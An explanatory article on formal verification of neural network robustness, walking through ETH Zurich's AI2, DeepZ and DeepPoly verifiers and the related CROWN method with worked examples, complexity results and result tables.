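# Neural network verifiers and certified training from ETH Zurich's SRI Lab

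## What does it mean to verify a neural network, and what did the ETH Zurich group set out to do?

Neural network verification tries to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in a given set. The set is usually infinite, so testing can check only some of its inputs. From 2018, the Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems Lab (SRI Lab) at ETH Zurich built a series of verifiers based on abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing ordinary programs. It also developed training methods that make networks easier to verify.

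A proof needs an exact statement, but for most neural networks nobody can state exactly what makes an answer correct. For example, nobody can define mathematically what makes a picture show a cat, which is why people train networks to recognize one. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, therefore calls a proof of full correctness unrealistic and turns to narrower requirements. A collision-avoidance network, for instance, should steer an aircraft right when another one approaches from the left. The requirement researchers have studied most is robustness, which means that a small change to the input should not change the answer.

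### Local robustness

A feed-forward classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the 784 pixel intensities of a 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies an activation function. This function is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. With ReLU, layer i computes vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢvᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ). The last layer typically leaves out the ReLU and produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

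Training fits a network's weights to examples but doesn't guarantee how the network behaves on inputs close to those examples. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the network gives a wrong output. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018), the first paper in the Zurich work, shows a handwritten 0 that an undefended network classifies as a 9 after an attack shifts the pixels by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

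To rule out such cases one must first fix which changes count. The usual perturbation region contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most some number ε. Mathematicians call this set an ℓ∞ ball, because the ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference at any single pixel. With ε = 0.1, a pixel of intensity 0.5 may take any value from 0.4 to 0.6, and every other pixel may move independently of it. Write fⱼ(x) for the score of class j on image x, and let k be the correct class. The network is locally robust at x if

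for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε and every class j ≠ k: fₖ(x′) > fⱼ(x′).

Verifiers accept other input regions and output requirements in the same format. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) describes a specification as a precondition φ, which defines the inputs, and a postcondition ψ, which defines the acceptable outputs. The verifier has to show that for every input in φ, the network's output is in ψ. For example, φ might contain all rotations of an image by up to 30 degrees, or all sensor readings within some range.

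The property is local, meaning that the formula covers only inputs near one image x. A global property, which holds over the whole input space, would be more useful, but Singh and colleagues note that such properties are hard even to state for vision and language, where a single pixel or feature has no clear meaning. In practice, researchers check the local property at many test images and report how often it holds.

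### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Attacking a neural network is a way to test its robustness that takes relatively little computation. An attack searches the perturbation region for an adversarial example. If it finds one, the network is not robust in that region. If it finds none, either no adversarial example exists there or the search missed one.

There are too many possible images to test one by one. Gehr and colleagues take a picture of the digit 8 with 84 bright pixels and allow each of these pixels to become brighter. Even counting only the values that a 64-bit computer number can represent, this gives more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ images. Proving that one particular attack fails is not enough either. For the handwritten 0 mentioned above, they proved that the same attack fails on a defended network at every strength from 0 to 0.3. But this attack pushes the image in a single direction, so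 the proof covers only a line through the region.

Researchers accordingly report three different accuracies, which are easy to confuse. Take an invented test set of 100 images:

- The network classifies 90 of them correctly when nobody has altered them. Its clean accuracy is 90%.
- For 70 of them the strongest attacks tried find no adversarial example. Its empirical robust accuracy is 70%.
- For 60 of them a verifier proves the correct class over the whole perturbation region. Its certified accuracy is 60%.

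The true number of robust images is between 60 and 70. Stronger attacks can lower the upper bound, and better verifiers can raise the lower bound. Each of the ten undecided images either has an adversarial example that no attack has found or is robust but has not been proven so.

Certified accuracy therefore depends on both the network and the verifier. Singh's talk *Safe and Robust Deep Learning* gives the example of a network with about 311,000 neurons that classified 391 of 500 test images correctly. On the same network at ε = 0.002, a fast, coarse analysis certified none of them, and a slower, more precise one certified 322.

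A verifier is sound if it never returns "proven" for a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every instance. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown", even for a robust network. Soundness is essential because a "proven" result from an unsound verifier, like a failed attack, does not guarantee that the property holds.

### What exact answers cost

Ideally, a verifier is both sound and complete. Such verifiers exist for ReLU networks, but their running time is a problem. Each ReLU is either active, passing its input on, or inactive, outputting zero. If the state of every ReLU were known, the network would reduce to a single linear formula, which is easy to check. Over a perturbation region, however, many ReLUs can be in either state. With n such ReLUs, a naive solver has to check up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about 10⁹⁰ for n = 300.

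Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that no clever method avoids this in general. They considered the question of whether some allowed input leads to a given kind of output, and claimed that it is NP-complete, which puts it among a large family of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every instance. Their argument encodes a classic member of that family, 3-SAT, as a neural network. 3-SAT asks whether one can choose true or false for a set of variables so that every clause in a list, such as "A or B or not C", comes out true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU then handles a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃:

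y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

The result is 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 otherwise. A final neuron adds up the clauses' values, and the sum equals the number of clauses exactly when all of them hold. Anyone who could quickly decide whether the network can reach that sum could quickly solve 3-SAT.

Sälzer and Lange (2021) fixed two gaps in this argument in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. A network accepts any real number between 0 and 1, so the construction needs an extra piece that forces inputs towards the two ends. The original piece let every value in the range through, and they replaced it with one that works. The other half of the proof has to show that a "yes" answer is quick to check. Katz and colleagues had offered the input itself as the evidence, without showing that it can always be written down in reasonable space. Sälzer and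 Lange instead used the pattern of active and inactive neurons, which is always short enough. They also strengthened the result by showing that the problem stays hard for networks with just one layer.

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the search for a bad input is NP-complete even for ReLU networks that take a single number and have four neurons per layer, so the difficulty doesn't come from the number of pixels. Proving that all inputs are safe is the complement of that search, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) lists it as coNP-complete. Anyone can check an adversarial example by running the network on it, but a proof of robustness may have to be enormously long.

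This is the worst case, and real networks can be easier to verify. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It temporarily allows a neuron's output to be inconsistent with its input, then tries to repair the inconsistency. It splits the neuron into its two cases only after five repairs have failed. After splits on about a tenth of the neurons, the rest often had only one possible state.

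Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which 45 small networks replaced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network had five inputs and 300 ReLUs. This was a large advance over earlier dedicated tools, which had managed a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, but verification was slow. Checking one property, about a distant and much slower intruder, took about 110 hours of computing across 41 of the networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four. The longest local robustness proof, at one input point of one network, took four hours. Although the method is sound and complete in theory, Katz and colleagues ran it in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and conceded that rounding errors meant they could not strictly guarantee its results.

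An image classifier has hundreds or thousands of inputs and many thousands of neurons. In 2017, exact solvers were impractical for networks of that size.

### Running a program on a shape

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 as a theory of program analysis, is sound but incomplete. It runs a program once on a shape that contains all the inputs of interest, rather than on one input at a time. Suppose a program doubles a number and subtracts 5, and its input can be anything from 10 to 20. Doubling the whole interval gives 20 to 40, and subtracting 5 gives 15 to 35, so one pass bounds the output for infinitely many inputs.

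The final interval in this example is exact, but usually it is not, because the analysis has to describe the possible values with simple shapes, and the true set rarely has a simple shape. The shape used must contain the whole true set, though it may be larger. Gehr and colleagues illustrate the consequences with four points in the plane, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and a program that maps (x₁, x₂) to (2x₁ − x₂, x₂). The goal is to prove that the first output never falls below −2, which is true because its smallest value over the four points is −1.

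The smallest box that encloses the points has x₁ from 0 to 2 and x₂ from 1 to 3. It also contains the corner (0, 3), which was not among the inputs and gives a first output of −3. The analysis cannot distinguish this corner from a real input, so the proof fails even though the property holds. A family of shapes with slanted sides fits the points more closely and allows the proof to succeed.

An abstract domain is the family of shapes used, such as boxes. An abstract transformer is the rule that carries a shape through one step of a program, or one layer of a network, so that the resulting shape contains every value the step can produce. If every transformer meets this condition, the final shape contains every possible output. If the correct class has the highest score everywhere in that shape, the network is robust over the entire region. Otherwise, the answer is "unknown".

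A feed-forward network is easy to analyse in that it has no loops, but Singh and colleagues observe that the classical domains suit networks badly because networks contain so many non-linear steps. Every unstable ReLU, meaning one whose input can be negative or positive within the region, may force the analysis to enlarge the shape a little, and the excess can build up from layer to layer. More elaborate shapes limit this excess but take longer to compute. *Iterated Narrow Networks* also proves that even approximating a network's worst-case output to within a small constant is NP-hard, so a fast method has to be loose on some networks unless P = NP.

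### The group in Zurich

Martin Vechev, who leads the SRI Lab, came to neural network verification from programming languages. He took his doctorate at Cambridge and worked at IBM's research centre in New York from 2007 to 2011 before moving to ETH. His profile on a 2016 conference site, Researchr's *Martin Vechev*, still lists the group as the Software Reliability Lab and gives his interests as program analysis, program synthesis, concurrency and the application of machine learning to programming languages. The verification project worked in the opposite direction from that last interest, applying program analysis to neural networks.

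Timon Gehr and Matthew Mirman were the first two authors on the AI2 paper. Their co-author Petar Tsankov had a background in security and symbolic reasoning. Gagandeep Singh, then a doctoral student, became the main author of the later verifiers, with Markus Püschel, also of ETH, as a regular co-author. Mislav Balunović was part of the wider team.

According to Gehr and colleagues, no sound analyser at the time could handle convolutional networks, the standard design for images, in which a layer slides small filters across the picture. The group wanted one that scaled to these networks and was precise enough to prove useful properties of them. They also hoped that framing the problem as abstract interpretation would let them draw on decades of work on abstract domains and switch to better domains as they appeared. Their first system analysed networks of up to 53,000 neurons, while an ACAS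 Xu network has 300 ReLUs.

The group introduced AI2 in 2018, and in the same year DiffAI made the analysis part of training. DeepZ followed at the end of 2018. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) designed its approximations specifically for neural networks and also made it sound under floating-point arithmetic. DeepPoly, which computes tighter bounds, came in 2019. The group combined its verifiers in one public tool, ERAN, which could also call exact solvers. In the developers' own comparison, presented in Singh's talk, ERAN takes 227 seconds on an ACAS task that takes Reluplex more than 32 hours. MN-BaB, a complete verifier, followed in 2022, and the training methods SABR and TAPS in 2023.

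## How did AI2 and DeepZ enclose a network's outputs with boxes and zonotopes?

AI2 propagates several families of shapes through a network, mainly boxes and zonotopes, while DeepZ propagates only zonotopes and uses a ReLU rule made for them.

A very small network is enough to compare the methods. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between −1 and 1, and it computes

a = x₁ + x₂, b = x₁ − x₂, y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b).

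The property to prove is that y never exceeds 2.5, and it holds. If a and b are both positive, y equals a + b = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, y equals that one, which is also at most 2. If neither is positive, y is 0. The true range of y is therefore [0, 2].

### Boxes

A box consists of one interval per neuron. It is convenient to write each interval as a centre and a radius, so that [−1, 1] has centre 0 and radius 1. If c lists the centres and r the radii of the neurons entering layer i, the affine step turns them into

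new centre = Wᵢc + bᵢ, new radius = |Wᵢ|r,

where |Wᵢ| is the weight matrix with all minus signs removed. The signs don't matter for the radius because every input may move in either direction, and in the worst case they all move in whichever direction raises the sum. The ReLU rule is simpler still. ReLU never decreases when its input grows, so an interval [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

In the example, a and b both have centre 0 and radius 2, so their intervals are [−2, 2]. ReLU turns each interval into [0, 2], and adding them gives [0, 4] for y. This does not prove the property. For y to reach 4, a and b would both have to be 2, but they add up to 2x₁, so x₁ would have to be 2, which is outside its input range. The box includes this impossible case because it stores a separate interval for each neuron and does not record how the neurons depend on each other. Albarghouthi gives a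 simpler example, a network that computes −x + x. Its output is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1 the box rules give [−1, 1].

Boxes are fast to compute, since an affine layer takes one matrix multiplication for the centres and one for the radii. According to the 2025 monograph by Singh and colleagues, many verifiers run a box analysis first and use slower methods only for what it leaves unresolved. The monograph also traces the use of boxes on neural networks to Pulina and Tacchella in 2010, eight years before AI2. Boxes later became important for training.

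### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes each neuron by a formula instead of an interval:

v = α₀ + α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + … + αₘeₘ, with every eⱼ between −1 and 1.

The number α₀ is the centre, and e₁ to eₘ are noise terms, unknown values that represent how the input can vary. Different neurons can contain the same noise term, which links their values. The range of a single neuron extends from the centre by |α₁| + … + |αₘ| in both directions. Geometrically, stretching a point along one line segment per noise term gives a zonotope, a convex shape that is symmetric about its centre. If no two neurons share a noise term, the shape is a box. An ℓ∞ ball is therefore also a zonotope, with one noise term for each pixel.

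Zonotopes can represent the output of an affine layer exactly. A weighted sum of a zonotope's formulas, plus a constant, is another formula in the same noise terms. For any values of the noise terms, if the old formulas give the point v, the new ones give Wᵢv + bᵢ. The new zonotope therefore contains the images of all the old points and nothing else. In Albarghouthi's −x + x network, the formulas for −x and x cancel, leaving 0.

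In the example, let x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂, so a = e₁ + e₂ and b = e₁ − e₂. Each output still ranges over [−2, 2], but the pair (a, b) must lie in the diamond |a| + |b| ≤ 2. The diamond has half the area of the square that the box rules give, and it excludes the impossible point (2, 2).

The shared terms also help at the end, when the verifier compares the scores of two classes. In another example from Albarghouthi, one class has the score 2 + e₁ and the other 4 + e₁ + e₂. Their ranges, [1, 3] and [2, 6], overlap, so the ranges alone don't show which score is higher. Subtracting the first formula from the second gives 2 + e₂, which is always at least 1, so the second class always has the higher score.

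Unstable ReLUs are difficult to handle because their graph bends at zero, so applying one to a zonotope usually produces a shape that is not a zonotope. AI2 and DeepZ must therefore approximate the result, and they do so in different ways.

### AI2 splits the shape and joins it again

Gehr and colleagues rewrote networks as conditional affine transformations so that their rules would work for any abstract domain. Such a function is affine, a list of cases, each with a condition and a function, or a composition of these. The conditions may only compare one coordinate with another or with zero.

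The common layer types all fit this form. A convolutional layer becomes an affine layer followed by ReLUs. The affine layer has a large matrix that contains the filter's weights once for every position of the filter. A ReLU has two cases, one for each sign of its coordinate. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block of neurons, has one case for each position where the maximum could be.

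A domain then needs only three operations: the affine step, a meet that cuts a shape down to the part where a condition holds, and a join that encloses two shapes in one. At a ReLU, AI2 uses the meet to split the shape into its non-negative and negative parts, applies the matching case to each, and joins the results.

Gehr and colleagues work this through on the four points of the previous section, which the map (2x₁ − x₂, x₂) sends to new positions. They enclose the points in a zonotope with three noise terms, and after the map it is

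(0.5e₁ + e₂ − 0.5e₃, 2 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₃).

The first coordinate's minimum is −2, which is just enough for the proof that failed with a box. The next step is a ReLU on this coordinate. For the non-negative part, the meet restricts e₂ to [0, 1]. Part of the resulting shape still has negative first coordinates, because the exact intersection is not a zonotope. For the negative part, the meet restricts e₂ to [−1, 0], and the ReLU flattens this part into a line segment where the first coordinate is 0. The segment happens to lie inside the non-negative part's shape, so the join returns that shape.

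The first coordinate of the resulting shape ranges from −1 to 2, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. AI2 therefore cannot use this shape to prove that the first output is non-negative. It can still prove that the second output is at least as large as the first, which is the classification to be verified in the example.

AI2 can lose the most precision at the join, because one zonotope has to cover two different pieces and everything between them. It can delay this loss by keeping a set of zonotopes whose union covers the outputs. Each split can double the size of the set, so Gehr and colleagues limit it to N zonotopes. When the set exceeds this limit, AI2 joins the two zonotopes whose bounding boxes have the closest centres, and repeats this until N remain.

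### What AI2 could prove

Gehr and colleagues ran their experiments on ten images from MNIST, which contains 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, and ten from CIFAR-10, which contains 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. The perturbation was brightening with a bound δ, which lets every pixel with an intensity of at least 1 − δ take any value from its own up to 1 and keeps all other pixels fixed. This region is much smaller than an ℓ∞ ball with ε = δ, where every pixel can move both up and down. Six values of δ from 0.001 to 0.085 gave 60 properties for each dataset.

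On the convolutional MNIST network, AI2 checked each property within a minute and a half. Using boxes, it proved none of the properties for δ of 0.025 or more, while using zonotopes, it proved 80% of them at 0.025 and 0.045. On the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, checking a property could take up to an hour. Zonotopes had a smaller advantage there, and at the two largest values of δ they proved no more properties than boxes did.

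On the largest fully connected MNIST network, which had nine layers of 200 neurons, boxes proved 11 of the 60 properties and single zonotopes proved 43. Sets of up to 64 zonotopes proved only slightly more. Gehr and colleagues give a total of 45, but they also report gains at four of the six bounds, which would imply at least 47. General polyhedra, which are more precise than zonotopes, took several days even on the smallest networks.

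The AI2 paper also compared AI2 with Reluplex, allowing an hour for each property. On networks with up to 600 neurons, Reluplex usually finished in a few minutes, and the two tools proved about the same number of properties. With 1,200 neurons, AI2 proved 57 of the 60 properties using sets of 64 zonotopes, while Reluplex proved 3. With 1,800 neurons, Reluplex proved none, and without a time limit it often ran for more than 24 hours on properties that AI2 had already proven. Reluplex did disprove some properties of the largest network by finding counterexamples, which AI2 cannot do because it is incomplete.

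Gehr and colleagues then used AI2 to compare defences. For each of 20 random images, they looked for the longest step in the direction of one attack, the fast gradient sign method, over which AI2 could still prove the classification. The average was 0.026 for an undefended network, 0.031 and 0.042 for two defences that train against single-step attacks, and 0.209 for a defence that trains against a stronger, multi-step attack. These proofs cover only a line through the perturbation region, but they suggest that how a network is trained strongly affects what a verifier can prove about it.

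### DeepZ fits a parallelogram to the ReLU

AI2's ReLU rule works with any domain, but it isn't tailored to zonotopes or to ReLU. In the DeepZ paper, Singh and colleagues say the join makes the rule slow and imprecise. They replaced the split and the join with a formula.

Let v be the input of an unstable ReLU, with lower bound l < 0 and upper bound u > 0. The graph of the ReLU is flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). A zonotope can cover it with a parallelogram that has vertical sides at l and u and two edges of slope λ. The lower edge is the line λv. The upper edge must lie on or above both endpoints, (l, 0) and (u, u).

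For small λ, the point (u, u) determines how high the upper edge must be. The area of the parallelogram is then (1 − λ) · u · (u − l), which shrinks as λ grows. For large λ, the point (l, 0) determines it, and the area is λ · (−l) · (u − l), which grows with λ. The smallest area is at the slope where the upper edge passes through both points, λ = u/(u − l). This gives the DeepZ rule:

ReLU(v) becomes λv + μ + μ·e_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

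The term λv contains all of v's noise terms, scaled by λ, so it keeps the link to the input. The new noise term e_new covers the gap between the two edges, and μ is half the height of this gap. If the ReLU is stable, DeepZ needs no approximation and either keeps the formula for v or sets it to zero.

In the two-neuron example, both ReLUs have l = −2 and u = 2, so λ and μ are both ½. The rule gives

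DeepZ encloses ReLU(a) with the zonotope expression ½ + ½e₁ + ½e₂ + ½e₃ and ReLU(b) with ½ + ½e₁ − ½e₂ + ½e₄, where each eᵢ ranges from −1 to 1. Adding the two expressions cancels e₂ and encloses the output y with 1 + e₁ + ½e₃ + ½e₄.

The e₂ terms cancel, and the range of y is [−1, 3]. The upper bound is tighter than the 4 that boxes give, because the formulas still reflect that a and b cannot both be large. The lower bound is looser than the boxes' 0, because the parallelogram extends below zero for negative inputs. Both intervals are sound, so their overlap, [0, 3], is too, but it still doesn't prove that y is at most 2.5.

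The 2025 monograph also concludes that, in general, the DeepZ rule is no more precise than the box rule in theory but gives better results in practice because it preserves the dependence between a ReLU's input and its output. There is no best zonotope rule for an unstable ReLU. Intersecting the results of all sound rules would produce one if the result were always a zonotope, but the intersection of two zonotopes generally isn't. Albarghouthi therefore calls designing such rules something of an art and says it is hard to predict what will work well.

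Singh and colleagues prove in the DeepZ paper that their parallelogram has the smallest area any rule can achieve if it changes only the formula of the neuron being processed. They mention that one could instead minimize the volume of the whole zonotope, but this would take too much computation and could no longer handle each neuron separately. In the example, a rule that considered both neurons together could have succeeded, because the diamond |a| + |b| ≤ 2 also contains every possible pair of ReLU outputs, and the sum never exceeds 2 inside it.

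DeepZ is fast because it handles each neuron separately. Its rule takes time proportional to the number of noise terms, leaves the other neurons' formulas unchanged, and can run on all neurons of a layer in parallel. AI2 has to process a layer's ReLUs one after another, splitting and joining at each unstable one. DeepZ still slows down as ε grows, because more ReLUs become unstable and each adds a noise term. DeepZ also uses similar parallelograms for sigmoid and tanh, which AI2 did not support.

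### What DeepZ could prove

Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ on ℓ∞ balls around the first 100 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They first compared it with AI2 and Fast-Lin, another incomplete verifier, which uses linear approximations. For this comparison they used a fully connected MNIST classifier with 610 hidden units and radii ε from 0.005 to 0.03. DeepZ proved as many properties as Fast-Lin and was up to 2.5 times faster, while AI2 was clearly slower and proved fewer. A fourth tool, based on optimization duality, ran out of time on every property. The claim that DeepZ is tighter than AI2 is based on this experiment, not on a theorem.

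The paper's best-known result is that DeepZ proved 97% of the properties on a network of 88,500 hidden units at ε = 0.1, in 133 seconds on average. This network, ConvSuper, is a convolutional classifier for MNIST digits, and the group had trained it with DiffAI, its own method for making networks easier to verify. The other large networks had the same kind of training:

| Dataset | Network | Hidden units | ε | Proven | Average time |
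|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| MNIST | Skip | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| MNIST | ConvSuper | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

The number of neurons in a network is a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify. ConvSuper is two and a half times as large as the MNIST version of ConvBig, but DeepZ proved the same share of properties on both at ε = 0.1. Tripling ε on ConvBig cut the share from 97% to 37%. On colour photographs, DeepZ proved only half of the properties, even though ε was less than a tenth of the smallest value for the digits.

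How a network was trained affected how much DeepZ could prove, but the effect varied between networks. Singh and colleagues also used adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples found by an attack. On a fully connected MNIST network with 3,010 hidden units trained this way, DeepZ proved 95% of the properties at ε = 0.04. Adversarial training made little difference to what DeepZ could prove on the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks. On a small convolutional CIFAR-10 network trained with DiffAI, DeepZ proved 75% of the properties at ε = 0.01, more than on the undefended version.

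## How does DeepPoly obtain tighter bounds?

DeepPoly gives every neuron a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound, and rewrites both in terms of the input before computing numerical bounds. In DeepZ, the two lines that enclose an unstable ReLU must have the same slope. DeepPoly's bounds can have different slopes, so the lower one can fit the ReLU more closely.

### Two linear bounds and an interval

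General polyhedra, shapes with any number of flat sides, can describe a network's values precisely, but the number of sides can grow exponentially. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, therefore restricted the polyhedra. They treat a neuron's weighted sum and its ReLU as two separate variables, and for each variable v DeepPoly stores

- a linear expression in earlier variables that is never greater than v,
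- a linear expression in earlier variables that is never smaller than v,
- an interval [l, u] that contains every value the two expressions allow.

A network with n variables thus has only 2n linear constraints. For a weighted sum, both expressions are the sum itself, so affine layers lose no precision. As with zonotopes, the imprecision comes from unstable ReLUs.

Let v be the input of an unstable ReLU, with l < 0 < u, and let r be its output. The smallest convex region that contains the graph is a triangle with the sides

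r ≥ 0, r ≥ v, r ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

The triangle's upper side is the same line as the upper edge of DeepZ's parallelogram. The triangle also has two lower sides, but DeepPoly keeps only one as a lower bound, because with two per ReLU, a sum of p ReLUs would have 2ᵖ lower bounds.

Any lower bound r ≥ λv with λ between 0 and 1 is sound. The area between this line and the upper line is

½u(u − l) − ½λ(u² − l²).

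Because the area changes linearly with λ, it is smallest at one of the two extremes. This gives the DeepPoly rule:

λ = 0 if u ≤ −l, and λ = 1 if u > −l.

The new interval is [λl, u]. With λ = 1, it includes negative numbers because the linear bounds allow them, even though a ReLU never outputs any. If the ReLU is stable, both bounds are v or both are 0, so DeepPoly loses no precision.

### Back-substitution on the two-neuron network

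Back-substitution replaces each variable in a bound with that variable's own bound, layer by layer, until only inputs remain. The network from the previous section computes a = x₁ + x₂, b = x₁ − x₂, p = ReLU(a), q = ReLU(b) and y = p + q, with both inputs between −1 and 1.

1. Both a and b have the interval [−2, 2], so both ReLUs are unstable. Since u = −l, the areas for λ = 0 and λ = 1 are equal, and DeepPoly uses 0.
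2. The ReLU rule gives 0 ≤ p ≤ ½a + 1 and 0 ≤ q ≤ ½b + 1.
3. Inserting the intervals of p and q into y = p + q at this point would give [0, 4], the same as boxes. DeepPoly instead inserts the linear upper bounds, which gives y ≤ ½a + ½b + 2.
4. Replacing a and b with their definitions gives y ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½(x₁ − x₂) + 2 = x₁ + 2.
5. Since x₁ is at most 1, y is at most 3. The lower bounds of p and q are both 0, so y is at least 0.

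The range [0, 3] is tighter than the boxes' [0, 4] and the zonotope's [−1, 3]. It equals the overlap of those two ranges, but DeepPoly obtains it in a single analysis. The tighter range also helps in later layers. If another ReLU followed y, DeepPoly would treat it as stable and handle it exactly, while DeepZ on its own would treat it as unstable and add another approximation.

DeepPoly still cannot prove that y never exceeds 2.5. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both a and b are 1 and each ReLU outputs 1, but each upper line allows 1.5. Changing λ would not help, because the upper bound on y does not use the lower lines. Even the two full triangles allow p = q = 1.5 here. Proving the property requires either splitting into cases or constraining both neurons together, as the group's later verifiers kPoly and PRIMA do.

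The lower bound on y does depend on λ. With λ = ½ for both ReLUs, y ≥ ½a + ½b = x₁, which is at least −1. With λ = 1, y ≥ a + b = 2x₁, which is at least −2. All three choices of λ give an area of 4 for each ReLU, so area alone cannot identify the best one. Choosing λ by area is a quick rule of thumb that ignores the rest of the network. Later verifiers optimize the slopes for the property to be proved.

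When a variable has a negative coefficient, DeepPoly uses the variable's lower bound to bound the expression from above and its upper bound to bound the expression from below. For example, to bound z = p − q from above, it inserts the upper bound of p and the lower bound of q. This gives z ≤ ½a + 1 = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + 1, which is at most 2.

As with zonotopes, comparing two classes by the difference between their scores works better than comparing the scores' separate ranges. In the DeepPoly paper, the same network outputs two scores, ReLU(y) + ReLU(z) + 1 and ReLU(z), whose ranges, [1, 5.5] and [0, 2], overlap. When DeepPoly substitutes back from the difference, the ReLU(z) terms cancel, leaving ReLU(y) + 1, which is between 1 and 4, so the first score is always higher.

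### What back-substitution costs

In a network with L layers of at most N neurons each, tracing one neuron back through one layer takes up to about N² operations. DeepPoly traces every neuron back through up to L layers, because each ReLU rule needs the interval of its input. This takes on the order of L²N³ operations in total, compared with LN² for boxes. Doubling the depth multiplies the work by about four, and doubling the width multiplies it by about eight.

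Singh and colleagues point out that one can trade precision for time by stopping substitution at an intermediate layer, where the stored intervals already give a sound bound, or by running it in full for only some neurons. A computer can also process the neurons of a layer in parallel, since they don't depend on each other.

### Sigmoid, tanh and max pooling

Sigmoid and tanh are S-shaped functions that bend upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. Let g be either function. Since g always increases, the output interval is [g(l), g(u)]. The linear bounds use two slopes. One is the slope of the chord, the straight line between the curve's endpoints at l and u. The other is the smaller of the curve's slopes at l and u, which is its smallest slope in the interval.

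If l is positive, the curve lies above the chord, so the chord is the lower bound. Otherwise the lower bound starts at (l, g(l)) and rises with the smaller slope, so the curve cannot fall below it. The upper bound is the chord if u is at most 0, and otherwise a line with the smaller slope that ends at (u, g(u)).

For max pooling, DeepPoly first checks whether one input's lower bound exceeds the upper bounds of all the others in the block. If so, that input is always the largest, and the output equals it. If not, DeepPoly uses the input with the highest lower bound as the output's lower bound, and a constant, the highest upper bound in the block, as its upper bound.

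These rules assume exact arithmetic. To stay sound under floating-point arithmetic, DeepPoly stores each coefficient as a small interval and rounds its lower end down and its upper end up.

### CROWN reached the same relaxation

Zhang, Weng and colleagues, machine learning researchers at UCLA, MIT and IBM Research, independently developed an almost identical method called CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). For an unstable ReLU, CROWN uses the same upper line as DeepPoly and also chooses a lower slope of 0 or 1 by area. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020), a later paper from the Zurich group, states that the full version of CROWN is as precise as DeepPoly.

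The ReLU rules differ only when u = −l, where CROWN uses slope 1 and DeepPoly uses slope 0. This difference matters in the two-neuron example, where CROWN's choice gives a range of [−2, 3] for y. In real networks, u should rarely equal −l exactly.

The presentation is quite different. CROWN has no abstract domain. Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem that bounds each output by two linear functions of the input and gives their coefficients as products of matrices. If Λ contains the coefficients of the upper function, its largest value over a perturbation region of radius ε around x₀ is

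Λx₀ + ε‖Λ‖_q + a constant.

For an ℓ∞ ball, ‖Λ‖_q is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. With other values of q, the same formula covers regions that limit the total change to the image or the change's Euclidean length. DeepPoly instead starts from an interval for each input.

DeepPoly tries to prove the property for a fixed ε, while CROWN, by Zhang and colleagues, searches for the largest ε at which the proof still succeeds. It narrows down this value by repeating the whole analysis with larger or smaller ε. For sigmoid, tanh and arctan, CROWN uses lines that touch the curve, and it can also use quadratic bounds.

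Zhang and colleagues tested CROWN's first implementation, written in Python, on fully connected networks using a single processor core. They compared it with Fast-Lin, which uses the same upper line but a lower line with slope u/(u − l). On a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.00169, 26% larger than Fast-Lin's 0.00134, but took an average of 17 seconds instead of 9.

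Singh and colleagues state that Fast-Lin and DeepZ are equally precise on fully connected ReLU networks. On these networks, DeepPoly and DeepZ therefore differ only in the slope of the lower line, which suggests that DeepPoly's bounds should usually, but not always, be tighter.

### What DeepPoly could prove

Singh and colleagues tested DeepPoly on the same test images as DeepZ, leaving out those that the network misclassified. On the fully connected MNIST network with 610 hidden units, it was both faster and more precise than AI2, Fast-Lin and DeepZ. On larger networks they compared it only with DeepZ:

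| Dataset | Network | Hidden units | ε | Proven by DeepZ | Proven by DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
| MNIST | Fully connected | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% |
| MNIST | Fully connected, sigmoid | 3,010 | 0.03 | 23% | 80% |
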